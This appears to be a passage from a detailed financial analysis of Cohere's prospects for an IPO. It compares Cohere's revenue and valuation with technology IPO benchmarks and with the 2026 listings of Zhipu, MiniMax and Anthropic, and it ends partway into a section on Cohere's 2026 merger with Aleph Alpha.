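In the year to September 2026, Cohere probably took in more revenue than most American technology companies had when they went public. But it took in less than half as much as the typical software company that listed in 2025. The two comparisons differ so much because only a handful of software companies listed in 2025, and most of them were big.

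Most published records use trailing revenue, whereas Cohere publicises ARR. Its $240 million of ARR at the end of 2025 corresponds to about $120 million of revenue for that year. For September 2026, the growth rate that Dina reported implies ARR of about $400 million and trailing revenue of about $285 million. When other companies' figures are trailing revenue, the fair comparison is with Cohere's trailing revenue.

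### Technology listings since 1980

Jay Ritter, an emeritus professor at the University of Florida, keeps the standard long record of American IPOs. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 3,378 technology listings between 1980 and 2025 and takes each company's trailing revenue from its prospectus. His technology group covers hardware, telecoms and internet companies as well as software, but not biotechnology. These are the medians for selected years:

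| Year | Listings | Trailing revenue at the time | In 2025 dollars | Age in years | Share profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 22 | $16m | $66m | 6.5 | 91% |
| 1990 | 32 | $29m | $71m | 8.5 | 94% |
| 1999 | 370 | $12m | $23m | 4 | 14% |
| 2004 | 61 | $56m | $95m | 8 | 44% |
| 2010 | 33 | $120m | $175m | 11 | 64% |
| 2014 | 53 | $91m | $123m | 11 | 17% |
| 2019 | 38 | $206m | $260m | 11 | 29% |
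| 2021 | 126 | $208m | $241m | 12 | 22% |
| 2023 | 9 | $7m | $7m | 6 | 33% |
| 2025 | 34 | $93m | $93m | 12 | 24% |

The typical company that listed in 1999, near the top of the dot-com boom, was four years old and had $12 million of revenue. The typical company that listed twenty years later was eleven years old and had about eleven times as much revenue after inflation. Profit became much less common over the whole period, so Cohere's losses would not be unusual. It would be slightly young, at eight years old if it listed in 2027, compared with the 2025 median of twelve.

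The medians since 2022 vary widely from year to year because so few companies listed. For 2025, Ritter includes three direct listings, in which a company puts its shares on an exchange without the usual sale by banks. Excluding them raises the median from $93 million to about $136 million, which is also the median for the 23 companies backed by venture capital.

Cohere's 2025 revenue of about $120 million falls between those two figures. The $240 million headline figure would wrongly place it level with the median software company that listed in 2021.

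By September 2026, Cohere's estimated revenue of $285 million had passed the median at listing for every year since 1980. The highest median, for 2009, was about $262 million in 2025 dollars, and prices would have had to rise by almost 9 percent in 2026 for it to match Cohere's revenue.

A median shows only the middle of a group. Ritter (2026), in a companion *Initial Public Offerings* report on sales, sorts the 2,824 companies from all industries that listed between 2001 and 2025 by their trailing revenue in 2024 dollars:

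| Trailing revenue | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10m | 678 | 24% |
| $10m to $50m | 293 | 10% |
| $50m to $100m | 290 | 10% |
| $100m to $500m | 814 | 29% |
| $500m or more | 749 | 27% |

Cohere belongs in the fourth group on either date, though its 2025 revenue would only just have qualified. It had more revenue than at least 45 percent of these companies and less than at least 27 percent. The smallest group makes Cohere's ranking look better than it should, because it includes hundreds of biotechnology companies that listed with no sales while they were still testing their drugs.

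### The software companies of 2025

SaaStr's *Meritech's Look at 2025 Exits*, which uses figures compiled by the venture capital firm Meritech, reports that only six companies that sell purely software or software infrastructure went public in 2025, against 27 in 2021. Their median trailing revenue was $616 million, up 35 percent in a year. Their median free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus 5 percent of revenue, so the typical company spent slightly more than it brought in.

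Other counts of the same year give very different results, even though all of them use a year's revenue rather than ARR:

| Source | Companies counted | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mondaq | IPOs outside life sciences | $21m median |
| Ritter | Technology, with direct listings | $93m median |
| Ritter | Technology with venture backing | $136m median |
| Meritech, via SaaStr | Technology other than software | $378m median |
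| Meritech, via SaaStr | Software | $616m median |
| PitchBook, via freewritings.law | Technology | $831m average |

The lowest figure, from Mondaq's *2026 IPO Report* (2026), probably reflects a large number of very small companies. The same report gives a median of $193 million for 2017 to 2021, so the mix of companies must have changed a lot. Ritter excludes many tiny issuers by leaving out shares priced below $5 and small offerings that the banks don't guarantee to sell. The highest figure, from freewritings.law's *VC Backed IPOs in 2025* (2025), which draws on the data company PitchBook, is an average, and four companies with more than $1 billion of revenue pulled it up.

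The software companies are the closest match to Cohere's business, but their median is the weakest statistically because there are only six of them. It is the midpoint between the third and fourth companies' revenue, so one more listing could have moved it by $100 million. Even so, the typical software company in this group is unlikely to have had revenue nearly as low as Cohere's.

To compare ARR with ARR, the $616 million has to be converted. For a company growing steadily at 35 percent a year, December's revenue times twelve is about 1.14 times the year's revenue, so the median company would have had ARR of roughly $700 million. This is how Cohere compares with it:

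| | Cohere at the end of 2025 | Cohere in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARR, as a share of the software median | 34% | 57% |
| Trailing revenue, as a share of the software median | 19% | 46% |

The shares are lower on trailing revenue because Cohere has grown much faster than these companies, so its revenue earlier in the period was further below its current level than theirs was.

### Some individual listings

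The design software company Figma and the security company Netskope listed in 2025. Entrata, which sells software to landlords, was pursuing an IPO in May 2026, according to *Entrata IPO Shows Profitable SaaS Can Still Win* (Walker, 2026).

| Company | ARR | Revenue | Yearly growth | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figma, July 2025 | About $1bn | $821m, trailing | Almost 50% | Profit in early 2025 |
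| Netskope, September 2025 | $707m | $538m, year to January 2025 | 33% | $355m loss, year to January 2025 |
| Entrata, seeking a listing in 2026 | About $575m | $509m, 2025 | 24% | $51m profit, 2025 |
| Cohere, September 2026 | About $400m | About $285m, trailing | Over 165% | Probably a loss |

The ARR figures for Figma and Entrata are implied. Entrata's is its first-quarter 2026 revenue multiplied by four, according to ontargetish's *Entrata IPO at $575M ARR, 23% growth*.

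Netskope is the most useful comparison for Cohere because it sold to large organisations and was losing a lot of money. Its public filing reported $707 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), according to CRN's *Netskope Files IPO Plans, Discloses $707 Million In ARR*. Sacra puts its net loss at $354.5 million for the year to January 2025, about 66 cents for every dollar of revenue. Investors still ordered about 20 times as many shares as Netskope was selling, and the company raised $908 million, according to Bloomberg's *Cybersecurity Firm Netskope Raises $908.2 Million in US IPO* (2025).

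But Netskope's losses were shrinking. In the six months to July 2025, its operations brought in slightly more cash than they used, whereas a year earlier they had a net outflow of 42 cents per dollar of revenue. Quartr's *Netskope (NTSK) Registration Filing summary* also shows its gross margin rising from 62 to 71 percent over the same period. Cohere's margin is similar, at about 70 percent, and higher than Entrata's 60 percent. But Cohere's margin barely changed in 2025, and its spending is about to rise.

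The customer lists are less alike. Netskope had 4,317 customers, including more than 30 percent of the Fortune 100, according to SaaStr's *The Latest B2B IPO is Netskope and It's Fire*. Its average customer paid about $164,000 a year, so the company could lose several without much effect on its revenue. Cohere's 300 customers pay an average of about $1.3 million a year.

Netskope also used a fairly strict definition of ARR. According to Ordway's *Netskope's SaaS Metrics at IPO*, it excluded training, hardware sales and professional services such as installation, but counted a contract until the customer gave notice that it would not renew. Cohere hasn't published its definition. If Cohere counts any of the work its engineers do inside customers' data centres, its $400 million would be lower under Netskope's definition.

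Software companies with much less revenue than Cohere have gone public. Castlight Health, which sold software for managing health benefits, listed in March 2014 after a year with about $12 million of revenue and $75 million of expenses, according to Mattermark, a startup data company. C3.ai, which sells AI software to large businesses, listed in December 2020. It had lost $69.4 million on revenue of $156.7 million in its last full financial year, and its shares more than doubled on the first day, according to SentimenTrader's *Young and unprofitable*.

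C3.ai's revenue would be nearly $190 million in 2025 dollars, well above Cohere's 2025 revenue and well below Cohere's revenue over the latest twelve months. C3.ai and Castlight both listed when investors were unusually keen. Mattermark noted that Castlight had set off talk of a bubble, and the average technology IPO of 2020 rose 63 percent on its first day, according to Ritter. These cases show that a company of Cohere's size can list in a hot market, but they are poor evidence about whether it could list in an ordinary one.

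### The $100 million rule

For years, startup investors thought a software company could go public once it reached $100 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR). Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, one of Netskope's backers, said in Morningstar's *Netskope’s Listing, an Increasing Rarity in Cybersecurity, Sees Gains on First Day* that a decade earlier, that much ARR, a $1 billion valuation and strong growth "could get you public".

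Ritter's figures suggest that he remembers correctly. Between 2010 and 2016, the median trailing revenue of newly listed technology companies stayed between $91 million and $141 million. But $100 million was close to typical then and was never a minimum. Roughly half of the companies that listed in 2014 had less.

Inflation accounts for part of the change since. A company would have needed about $136 million in 2025 to match the buying power of $100 million in 2015. That was also the median revenue of the venture-backed technology companies that listed in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the old $100 million rule still roughly holds for technology as a whole, but not for software, where the median company that listed in 2025 had more than four times the adjusted amount.

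There is also a good reason for investors to care about the $100 million line. In an interview published by the broker Charles Schwab, *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?*, Ritter named sales as what separates the best IPOs from the worst. His tables compare technology companies above and below $100 million of trailing revenue, in 2024 dollars, for listings from 1980 to 2023 apart from the two boom years of 1999 and 2000. They measure how the shares did over three years against the wider market, starting from the first day's closing price:

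| | Under $100m | Over $100m |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable when listed | −12.7% | +15.6% |
| Unprofitable when listed | −19.2% | +11.1% |
| All technology IPOs | −15.6% | +13.7% |

Size made a difference of about 30 percentage points, and profit only about 5. An investor relying on these figures would prefer a large company that loses money to a small profitable one, which helps Cohere. But these are averages, and a few shares with very large gains can raise an average even when most of the group does badly.

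### Why software companies now list later

Private money is the main reason. A company that needed several hundred million dollars in the 1990s usually had to sell shares to the public. Netskope raised $1.44 billion privately in the 13 years before its IPO, according to Grolmus's *What's Next For Netskope*. According to PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Enterprise SaaS Public Comp Sheet and Valuation Guide*, the data and AI company Databricks raised $4 billion in one private round in December 2025, and the payments company Stripe has put off the need to list by arranging for employees to sell their shares privately. Cohere has now both raised money privately and arranged private share sales for its employees.

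Large investors also prefer companies whose shares they can buy and sell in large amounts. Suppose a software company with $100 million of ARR listed at 8.7 times ARR, the median in Meritech's 2025 group, and sold 12 percent of its shares, about the same proportion as Netskope. The offering would raise roughly $105 million. A fund that wanted a $50 million stake would have to buy almost half of the offering, and would struggle to sell it later without pushing the price down. The same stake would have been less than 6 percent of Netskope's offering.

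The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which reviews technology IPOs, found that investors were also much less interested in risky companies in 2025 than during the boom of 2020 and 2021. According to its *IPO Report YE 2025*, software fell from about half of the IPOs it reviewed in 2024 to less than a quarter in 2025. The firm attributes this partly to AI agents, which could replace some of the software that businesses now pay for, and expects the trend to hurt companies without strong AI products. This should be a bigger problem for Entrata than for Cohere, and it may mean that ordinary software companies face a higher bar than Cohere would.

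The revenue a company needs before listing could fall. Venture capital funds have paid out less to their own investors than they collected for four years in a row, and more than $4.3 trillion remains tied up in private companies worth at least $1 billion each, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook forecasts cautious improvement for venture-backed IPOs in 2026* (2026). That pressure may lead funds to push smaller companies to list. There were some signs of a wider recovery by the middle of 2026, when Zawya's *Liftoff Mobile valued at $4.18bln as shares rise 9% in Nasdaq debut* reported renewed demand for growing companies. But Rieger noted that technology shares had fallen sharply by late November.

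### When Cohere would reach the software median

If Cohere's ARR was $400 million at the end of September 2026 and keeps growing by 18 percent a quarter, the number of quarters it needs to reach a given target is

ln(target ÷ 400) ÷ ln(1.18).

Cohere would take 3.4 quarters, until early August 2027, to reach the $700 million of ARR that the median software company of 2025 would have had. Its trailing revenue would take longer to catch up because, at this growth rate, a full year's revenue is about 73 percent of the ARR at the end of that year. Cohere would therefore need ARR of about $840 million before its trailing revenue reached $616 million, which would take 4.5 quarters, until the middle of November 2027.

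| End of | ARR | Trailing revenue |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | $400m | $285m |
| December 2026 | $470m | $345m |
| March 2027 | $555m | $405m |
| June 2027 | $655m | $480m |
| September 2027 | $775m | $565m |
| December 2027 | $915m | $670m |

Companies publish accounts quarterly, so the first to show Cohere's revenue above the median would be those for the quarter ending in December 2027, which it would finish early in 2028.

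The date when Cohere's trailing revenue would pass the median depends less on the assumptions than one might expect. It would be late January 2028 if Cohere started from $370 million and grew 16 percent a quarter, and September 2027 if it started from $425 million and grew 21 percent. If Cohere started from the central estimate of $400 million and growth dropped at once to 12 percent a quarter, the date would slip only to about March 2028. Losing a contract worth $50 million a year would cancel out less than one quarter's growth.

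The target is less certain than Cohere's path towards it, because by late 2027 investors will be comparing Cohere with the companies that listed in 2026 and 2027. If Databricks or Stripe is among them, the median could be much higher. Cohere doesn't have to reach the median to list, however. No exchange sets a minimum for ARR, and half of the software companies that listed in 2025 were at or below that year's median.

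### What revenue leaves out

Fast growth can make up for low revenue, because investors pay for future sales. The median software company of 2025 would take in about $830 million in the year after its listing and $1.12 billion the year after that, if it kept growing at 35 percent. Cohere, starting from $285 million and growing 18 percent a quarter, would take in about $565 million and then $1.1 billion, almost catching up by the second year. Investors who believed that forecast would have little reason to be put off by Cohere's current size. But Cohere's quarterly growth rate has roughly halved since 2025, and few companies double their sales three years running.

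Research costs put Cohere at a disadvantage to ordinary software companies. A software company can sell its existing product for years without adding features, but a model maker that stops training new models is likely to lose customers to better ones fairly quickly. It therefore cannot cut research spending to reach a profit the way Netskope could trim its costs. Anthropic lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Cohere spends far less, but $285 million of revenue still supports less research at a model maker than it would at an ordinary software company.

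Whichever benchmark is used, the records include only companies that listed. They leave out any company that had $285 million of revenue and decided to stay private, or that tried to list and found no buyers. Ritter's tables can therefore show that Cohere's size is normal for a newly listed technology company, but not how likely a company of that size is to list.

Cohere's private valuation may be a bigger obstacle than its revenue. Bloomberg put it at $20.5 billion before the new money in October 2026, as Dina reported, which is about 51 times ARR. At the 2025 software median of 8.7 times, Cohere would need about $2.4 billion of ARR to justify that valuation, which it would not reach until mid-2029 at 18 percent growth a quarter. It could list for less than its private investors paid, as some software companies have done. Shares in the median company of Meritech's group traded 10 percent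 below its last private price. A fall of that size would be tolerable, but the software median implies a much larger one for Cohere. Figma was valued at nearly $20 billion in its IPO, or about 24 times trailing revenue, and even at that multiple Cohere would be worth only about $7 billion. Investors would have to value Cohere as an AI model maker for it to list soon at anything like $20 billion.

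## How AI model makers fared on the stock market

Three companies whose main business is building AI models have gone public since Gomez argued in October 2025 that investors wanted a "pure play" AI stock. Zhipu and MiniMax, both Chinese, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic listed in New York in November. All three closed their first day above the offer price, so Gomez seems to have been right about demand. The two Chinese companies were much smaller than Cohere is now. But investors paid far less for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue than Cohere's private backers paid in October 2026, and anyone considering Cohere's shares would compare the two prices.

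### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Zhipu began trading on 8 January 2026. It grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in Beijing and sells models to Chinese businesses and public bodies. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, began trading a day later. It earns most of its revenue from consumer apps for making videos and chatting with invented characters.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | $43m | $31m |
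| Latest results before listing | Six months to June 2025 | Nine months to September 2025 |
| Revenue in that period | $27m | $53m |
| Growth on a year earlier | 325% | 175% |
| Net loss in that period | $330m | $512m |
| Trailing revenue | About $64m | About $65m |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Money raised | About $560m | About $620m |
| First-day change | +13% | +109% |

Zhipu and MiniMax each had less than a quarter of the $285 million in revenue that Cohere probably took in over the year to September 2026. They were also losing much more relative to their size. Zhipu lost about $12 for every dollar of revenue. MiniMax lost almost $10, though most of that was an accounting charge on shares it had sold to earlier investors. When a company's value rises, so does the recorded value of what it owes such investors, and the increase counts as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.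 Without that charge and a few smaller items, MiniMax lost about $3.50 per dollar of revenue.

Zhipu is the closer match for Cohere. About 85 percent of Zhipu's 2024 revenue came from models installed on customers' own systems, and Sacra estimates that private deployments make up the same share of Cohere's revenue. Zhipu's gross margin that year was about 56 percent, compared with Cohere's 70 percent. Investors have therefore already bought shares in a smaller, less profitable company that sells in a similar way.

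Cohere could hardly follow Zhipu to Hong Kong, however. It sells Western governments and defence contractors independence from foreign suppliers, and would have trouble explaining a listing on a Chinese exchange. Investors in New York, London and Toronto are different, and may not want a model maker with revenue as low as Zhipu's.

The Hong Kong share prices are also weaker evidence than the listings themselves. Each company sold less than a tenth of its shares, and more than half of those went to cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before the offering opens and agree to hold for six months. That left few shares to trade, so modest buying could move the price a lot. By late February 2026 both companies' shares traded at more than four times their offer price, and the shortage of shares probably contributed.

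### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, was hundreds of times larger than Cohere. It took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Anthropic says on its investor website that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, while Cohere counts 300 customers in total.

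Most of Anthropic's net loss did not come from its operations. The first version of its prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. By the end of September, the loss for the year had reached $104 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the $80 billion to the revaluation of notes that convert into shares. MiniMax's results showed the same effect. The third-quarter figures support his explanation, because the net loss grew by about $23 billion while the operating loss was $567 million.

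That operating loss followed a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the change to the cost of renting extra computing power for short periods. Anthropic was close to breaking even on its operations when it listed, while Cohere is aiming for a profit by 2029. Investors who have read Anthropic's accounts may be less impressed than they would have been in 2025 by Gomez's remark that many competitors lose money on each customer.

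Cohere's future commitments are smaller than Anthropic's relative to revenue. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Cohere's planned investment in Canada through 2031 is about seven times its ARR, and the federal government may pay for some of it. If AI demand weakened, Anthropic would have more trouble cutting its costs to match. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, while Cohere hasn't published its cash balance.

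### The offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American regulator. It published the prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November, about five and a half months after the announcement.

Two days before trading began, Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It then sold 980 million shares, 19 percent more, at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The banks later used an option to buy more shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, a record for an IPO.

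Buyers accepted very little control in return. Anthropic's founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. This is encouraging for Cohere, which may need shares with extra votes to stay Canadian-owned, although as a smaller and slower-growing company it would have less bargaining power.

### How Anthropic's shares have traded

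According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, the shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99. They closed the day at $97.17, fell below the offer price within a week and rose to new highs the week after.

| Date | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83, the offer price | |
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close | +17% |
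| 23 November | About $87.70 at the close | +6% |
| 24 November | $81.91 at the close | −1% |
| 27 November | About $91.80 at the close | +11% |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close | +28% |
| 3 December | About $121 at the close | +46% |
| 4 December | $114.44 in early trading | +38% |

(The approximate prices are worked out from the percentage changes that news outlets reported for the next trading day.)

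The fall on 24 November worried people well beyond Anthropic's shareholders. Banks usually set an offer price below what they expect the shares to fetch, so a drop below it suggests they misjudged demand. A long slump could also have lowered private startups' valuations, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) noted. According to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026), one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", though the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive.

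The slump was short. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 that week, then rose 11 percent on 27 November and almost 16 percent on 30 November, when they closed above $100 for the first time, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they reached a new high of $124.17 but had fallen to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

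Some of the recovery probably came from index funds, which have to buy a large company's shares when it joins an index they follow, such as the S&P 500. The index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its main global indexes as of the close on 30 November, the day of the 16 percent rise. An analytics firm estimated that such funds could buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Cohere would get much less of this buying in New York, though it might get more in Toronto, where a $20 billion company would be a noticeable part of the main index.

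Anthropic's share price rose 68 percent from its low to its high in less than two weeks. Between 24 November and 3 December, Anthropic's listing went from a reason for Cohere to wait to a reason to go ahead. Cohere can't time an IPO to swings like these, but it could prepare and then wait for a calm period.

### Revenue multiples at listing

Two valuations of Anthropic have been reported, and they give different revenue multiples. Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that one counts only existing shares, about 13.09 billion after the offering as Anthropic then planned it. The other also counts staff options and other rights that may become shares later, for a total of about 18 billion. At the first day's closing price, the smaller count gives the "nearly $1.3 trillion" that Rieger reported, and the larger gives the $1.75 trillion in Gulf News.

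A small part of Anthropic's trailing revenue also has to be estimated. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Given its revenue for 2025, and assuming that sales didn't fall, it must have taken in between $1.4 billion and $3.2 billion in the last quarter of that year. Adding the midpoint of that range gives a total of about $35.5 billion.

| | Value at the offer price | Trailing revenue | Multiple |
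|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 440m shares × HK$116.20 = $6.6bn | $64m | 103 |
| MiniMax | 305m shares × HK$165 = $6.5bn | $65m | 100 |
| Anthropic, existing shares | 13.09bn shares × $83 = $1.09tn | $35.5bn | 31 |
| Anthropic, with options | 18bn shares × $83 = $1.5tn | $35.5bn | 42 |

Private valuations normally include options, so the multiple of 42 is the better comparison for Cohere. Cohere's backers also considered its ARR, and the nearest equivalent for Anthropic is third-quarter revenue times four, or $68 billion. Anthropic listed at 22 times that figure and traded at about 30 times on 4 December. The October round valued Cohere at about 51 times ARR.

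Applying these multiples to Cohere gives very different values:

| Multiple | Calculation | Value of Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu and MiniMax, trailing revenue | 100 × $285m | $28.5bn |
| Anthropic at its offer price, trailing revenue | 42 × $285m | $12bn |
| Anthropic at its offer price, latest quarter | 22 × $400m | $8.8bn |
| Anthropic on 4 December, latest quarter | 30 × $400m | $12bn |

Only the Hong Kong multiple supports the $20.5 billion valuation that Cohere's private investors accepted, and it is based on two companies that sold few shares to a different set of investors. Anthropic's multiple should carry more weight because it comes from the market where Cohere would more likely list and from a much larger volume of trading. However, it is a single case, and Anthropic's share price has moved by more than half since the listing.

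Cohere might not even get Anthropic's multiple, because it is growing more slowly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, while Cohere's ARR had grown about 2.7-fold. But Cohere is small and has more room to grow, whereas Anthropic would have to become the world's largest company by revenue to grow twelvefold again. MiniMax was growing only slightly faster than Cohere when it listed at 100 times revenue. An investor who thinks many governments will pay for sovereign AI could reasonably give Cohere a higher multiple than Anthropic, but would have to be quite optimistic to justify one more than twice as high.

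If Cohere's ARR keeps growing by 18 percent a quarter, it would reach about $685 million around the end of July 2027, enough to make the company worth $20.5 billion at 30 times ARR. At 22 times, Cohere would need about $930 million, which it would reach at the start of 2028. At the ordinary software multiple, it would take until the middle of 2029, so Cohere would benefit a lot if investors saw it as an AI model maker.

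### Appetite and competition for money

Anthropic published its prospectus in late October 2026 and listed in November, giving investors in New York their first audited accounts and share price from a leading model maker. Both should make a Cohere prospectus easier to judge. Brokers have also assigned analysts to Anthropic, and those analysts could cover Cohere without learning the industry from scratch. Needham, for example, began its coverage of Anthropic with a buy recommendation and a $150 target price, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Investors who made money on Anthropic may also look for a similar company, as Gomez seemed to hope when he congratulated his rival.

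Part of the case against Cohere's prospects is that Anthropic shares are no longer hard to buy. In July, private trades valued Anthropic at $1.2 trillion, and almost no shareholder was willing to sell, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*. Investors who wanted to own a model maker but couldn't buy Anthropic had a reason to consider Cohere. That reason has mostly gone now that anyone with a brokerage account can buy Anthropic shares.

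Anthropic's listing also took in a great deal of money. Rieger reported that many traders had probably sold other technology shares to buy it, but the daily prices only partly fit this account. On 19 November Anthropic rose 17 percent while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq index each fell more than 2 percent. Four days later other AI shares rallied and Anthropic fell. This looks like investors moving a fixed amount of money between Anthropic and other shares. But on 27 November Anthropic rose 11 percent and the Nasdaq rose 2.3 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Other market news that week could also explain most of the movement.

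If Cohere sold 12 percent of its shares at a valuation of $20.5 billion, it would raise about $2.5 billion, less than 3 percent of what Anthropic raised. Investors put up $93.5 billion in November, so they are unlikely to lack the cash for an offering of that size. Cohere would find it harder to persuade a fund manager to spend a week studying a company with $400 million of ARR when the manager could buy more of Anthropic, which takes in that much in a little over two days.

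More Anthropic shares will also come onto the market. The company has sold about 8.5 percent of its shares, including those the banks bought under their option. Staff could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day, but early holders usually have to wait up to six months before selling the rest. If they sold 5 percent of the remaining shares at the price of 4 December, buyers would need about $69 billion, almost as much as the original offering raised. These sales could come in the first half of 2027, when Cohere might otherwise want to list.

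Anthropic's debut probably makes it easier for Cohere to list, because it removed most of the doubt about whether American investors would buy shares in a model maker. But it probably also makes it harder for Cohere to list at the price its backers paid, because investors now have a reason to question paying more per dollar of sales for a smaller company with slower growth.

### Software shares and new listings in 2026

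In early February 2026, investors feared that AI agents would replace many business programs, and large American software companies lost about $830 billion of market value in about a week. CNBC reported on Cohere's memo soon afterwards. Cohere sells such agents, but a listing would still have meant raising money from funds that had just suffered large losses.

The market for very large listings then opened in the summer. SpaceX, which had bought the model maker xAI but earns most of its money from rockets and satellites, raised $75 billion in June. The total rose to $85.7 billion after its banks took up their option to buy more shares. The South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in July. SpaceX, SK Hynix and Anthropic together raised about $206 billion in less than six months. By mid-November SpaceX was worth about $1.95 trillion, more than the $1.77 trillion at its offer price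 but less than the $2.1 trillion at its first close.

These offerings are poor evidence of how a company of Cohere's size would fare. Funds can ignore a company worth $10 billion, but they can hardly ignore one worth over a trillion, because its share price affects the indexes that clients use to judge the funds. Liftoff Mobile, an advertising technology company valued at about $4 billion, is closer to Cohere in size, and its successful debut in the middle of the year is probably a better sign for Cohere than the record sums.

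Conditions worsened again in November, when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed. By the end of that week the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones index were in a correction, meaning they had fallen at least 10 percent from a recent peak. Investors were worried about inflation, rising interest rates and the cost of AI data centres. Jensen Huang's sudden resignation as head of the chipmaker Nvidia made things worse, and Nvidia's shares had their worst week since 2008. The company reinstated him on 23 November, and its shares rose nearly 30 percent that day.

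Anthropic completed its IPO during the turmoil, so some companies can still list in a bad week. A smaller company would probably have postponed, because its banks would have had fewer orders and losing a few large buyers could have left shares unsold. Prices have since recovered, though few investors will have forgotten how quickly they fell. The Dow had risen seven days in a row by 1 December, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻.

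### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has not listed, but Stan reported in November that the company plans to go public in 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far outstrips supply. He may be right, since Anthropic sold more shares than it first planned, and at a higher price. But he also benefits from saying so, because he will soon have shares of his own company to sell.

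Trading in OpenAI's private shares implied a value of $908 billion in July. If OpenAI sold the same proportion of its shares as Anthropic at that price, it would raise about $77 billion. An offering that big would occupy the banks and large investors for weeks, and a company of Cohere's size would be wise to avoid listing at the same time.

Cohere therefore has to decide when in 2027 to list. If it lists before OpenAI, it would still be only the second Western company that solely builds AI models to go public, but it would have less revenue to show. If it waits until late in the year, it may have grown enough to roughly justify its private valuation, but investors could by then own shares in both of its largest American rivals.

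## What Cohere did in 2026: mergers, private money and a government stake

Cohere spent 2026 buying other companies and raising money privately. Several of these moves could make it a stronger candidate for a later listing, but most made a listing in 2026 less necessary, and some made it harder.

### Chadwick and the employee share sale

The steps that look most like preparation for an IPO came in 2025. In August, Cohere announced a $500 million funding round and the hiring of Chadwick as finance chief in the same release. PSP Investments, a Cohere investor, republished it as *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation to accelerate enterprise efficiency*, which calls him a "former Uber exec". Data Phoenix, an AI news site, describes him as Uber's former acting finance chief, who helped guide Uber through its IPO. Nelson Chai was finance chief when Uber listed in May 2019, so Chadwick has experience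 with a very large IPO but did not run it.

The time between hiring a finance chief and listing varies widely. Uber listed about nine months after it hired Chai. Anthropic took 30 months to list after hiring its first finance chief, Krishna Rao, in May 2024. OpenAI hired Sarah Friar a month after Rao's hiring and is still private. The same gaps would put Cohere's listing anywhere from May 2026 to February 2028 or later. Cohere needed a finance chief whether or not it planned to list, since it had hundreds of staff and had just raised half a billion dollars.

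The employee share sale of October 2025 could also be a sign either that Cohere is preparing for an IPO or that it plans to stay private. Companies sometimes arrange such sales before an IPO, partly so that staff are less eager to sell as soon as trading begins. But a company can use them to stay private for longer, as Stripe has, because employees who have already sold a substantial number of shares have less reason to press for a listing.

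That relief is temporary. Cohere's valuation has nearly tripled since the sale, so its staff's shares are worth much more on paper, and people who joined afterwards have not had a chance to sell. Cohere will probably have to arrange another sale within a year or two if it doesn't list.

### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced on 24 April 2026 that they planned to combine. Aleph Alpha builds language models for German companies and public bodies and had raised about $126 million in venture funding, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). The companies call the deal a merger, but a source told BetaKit in April that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha.

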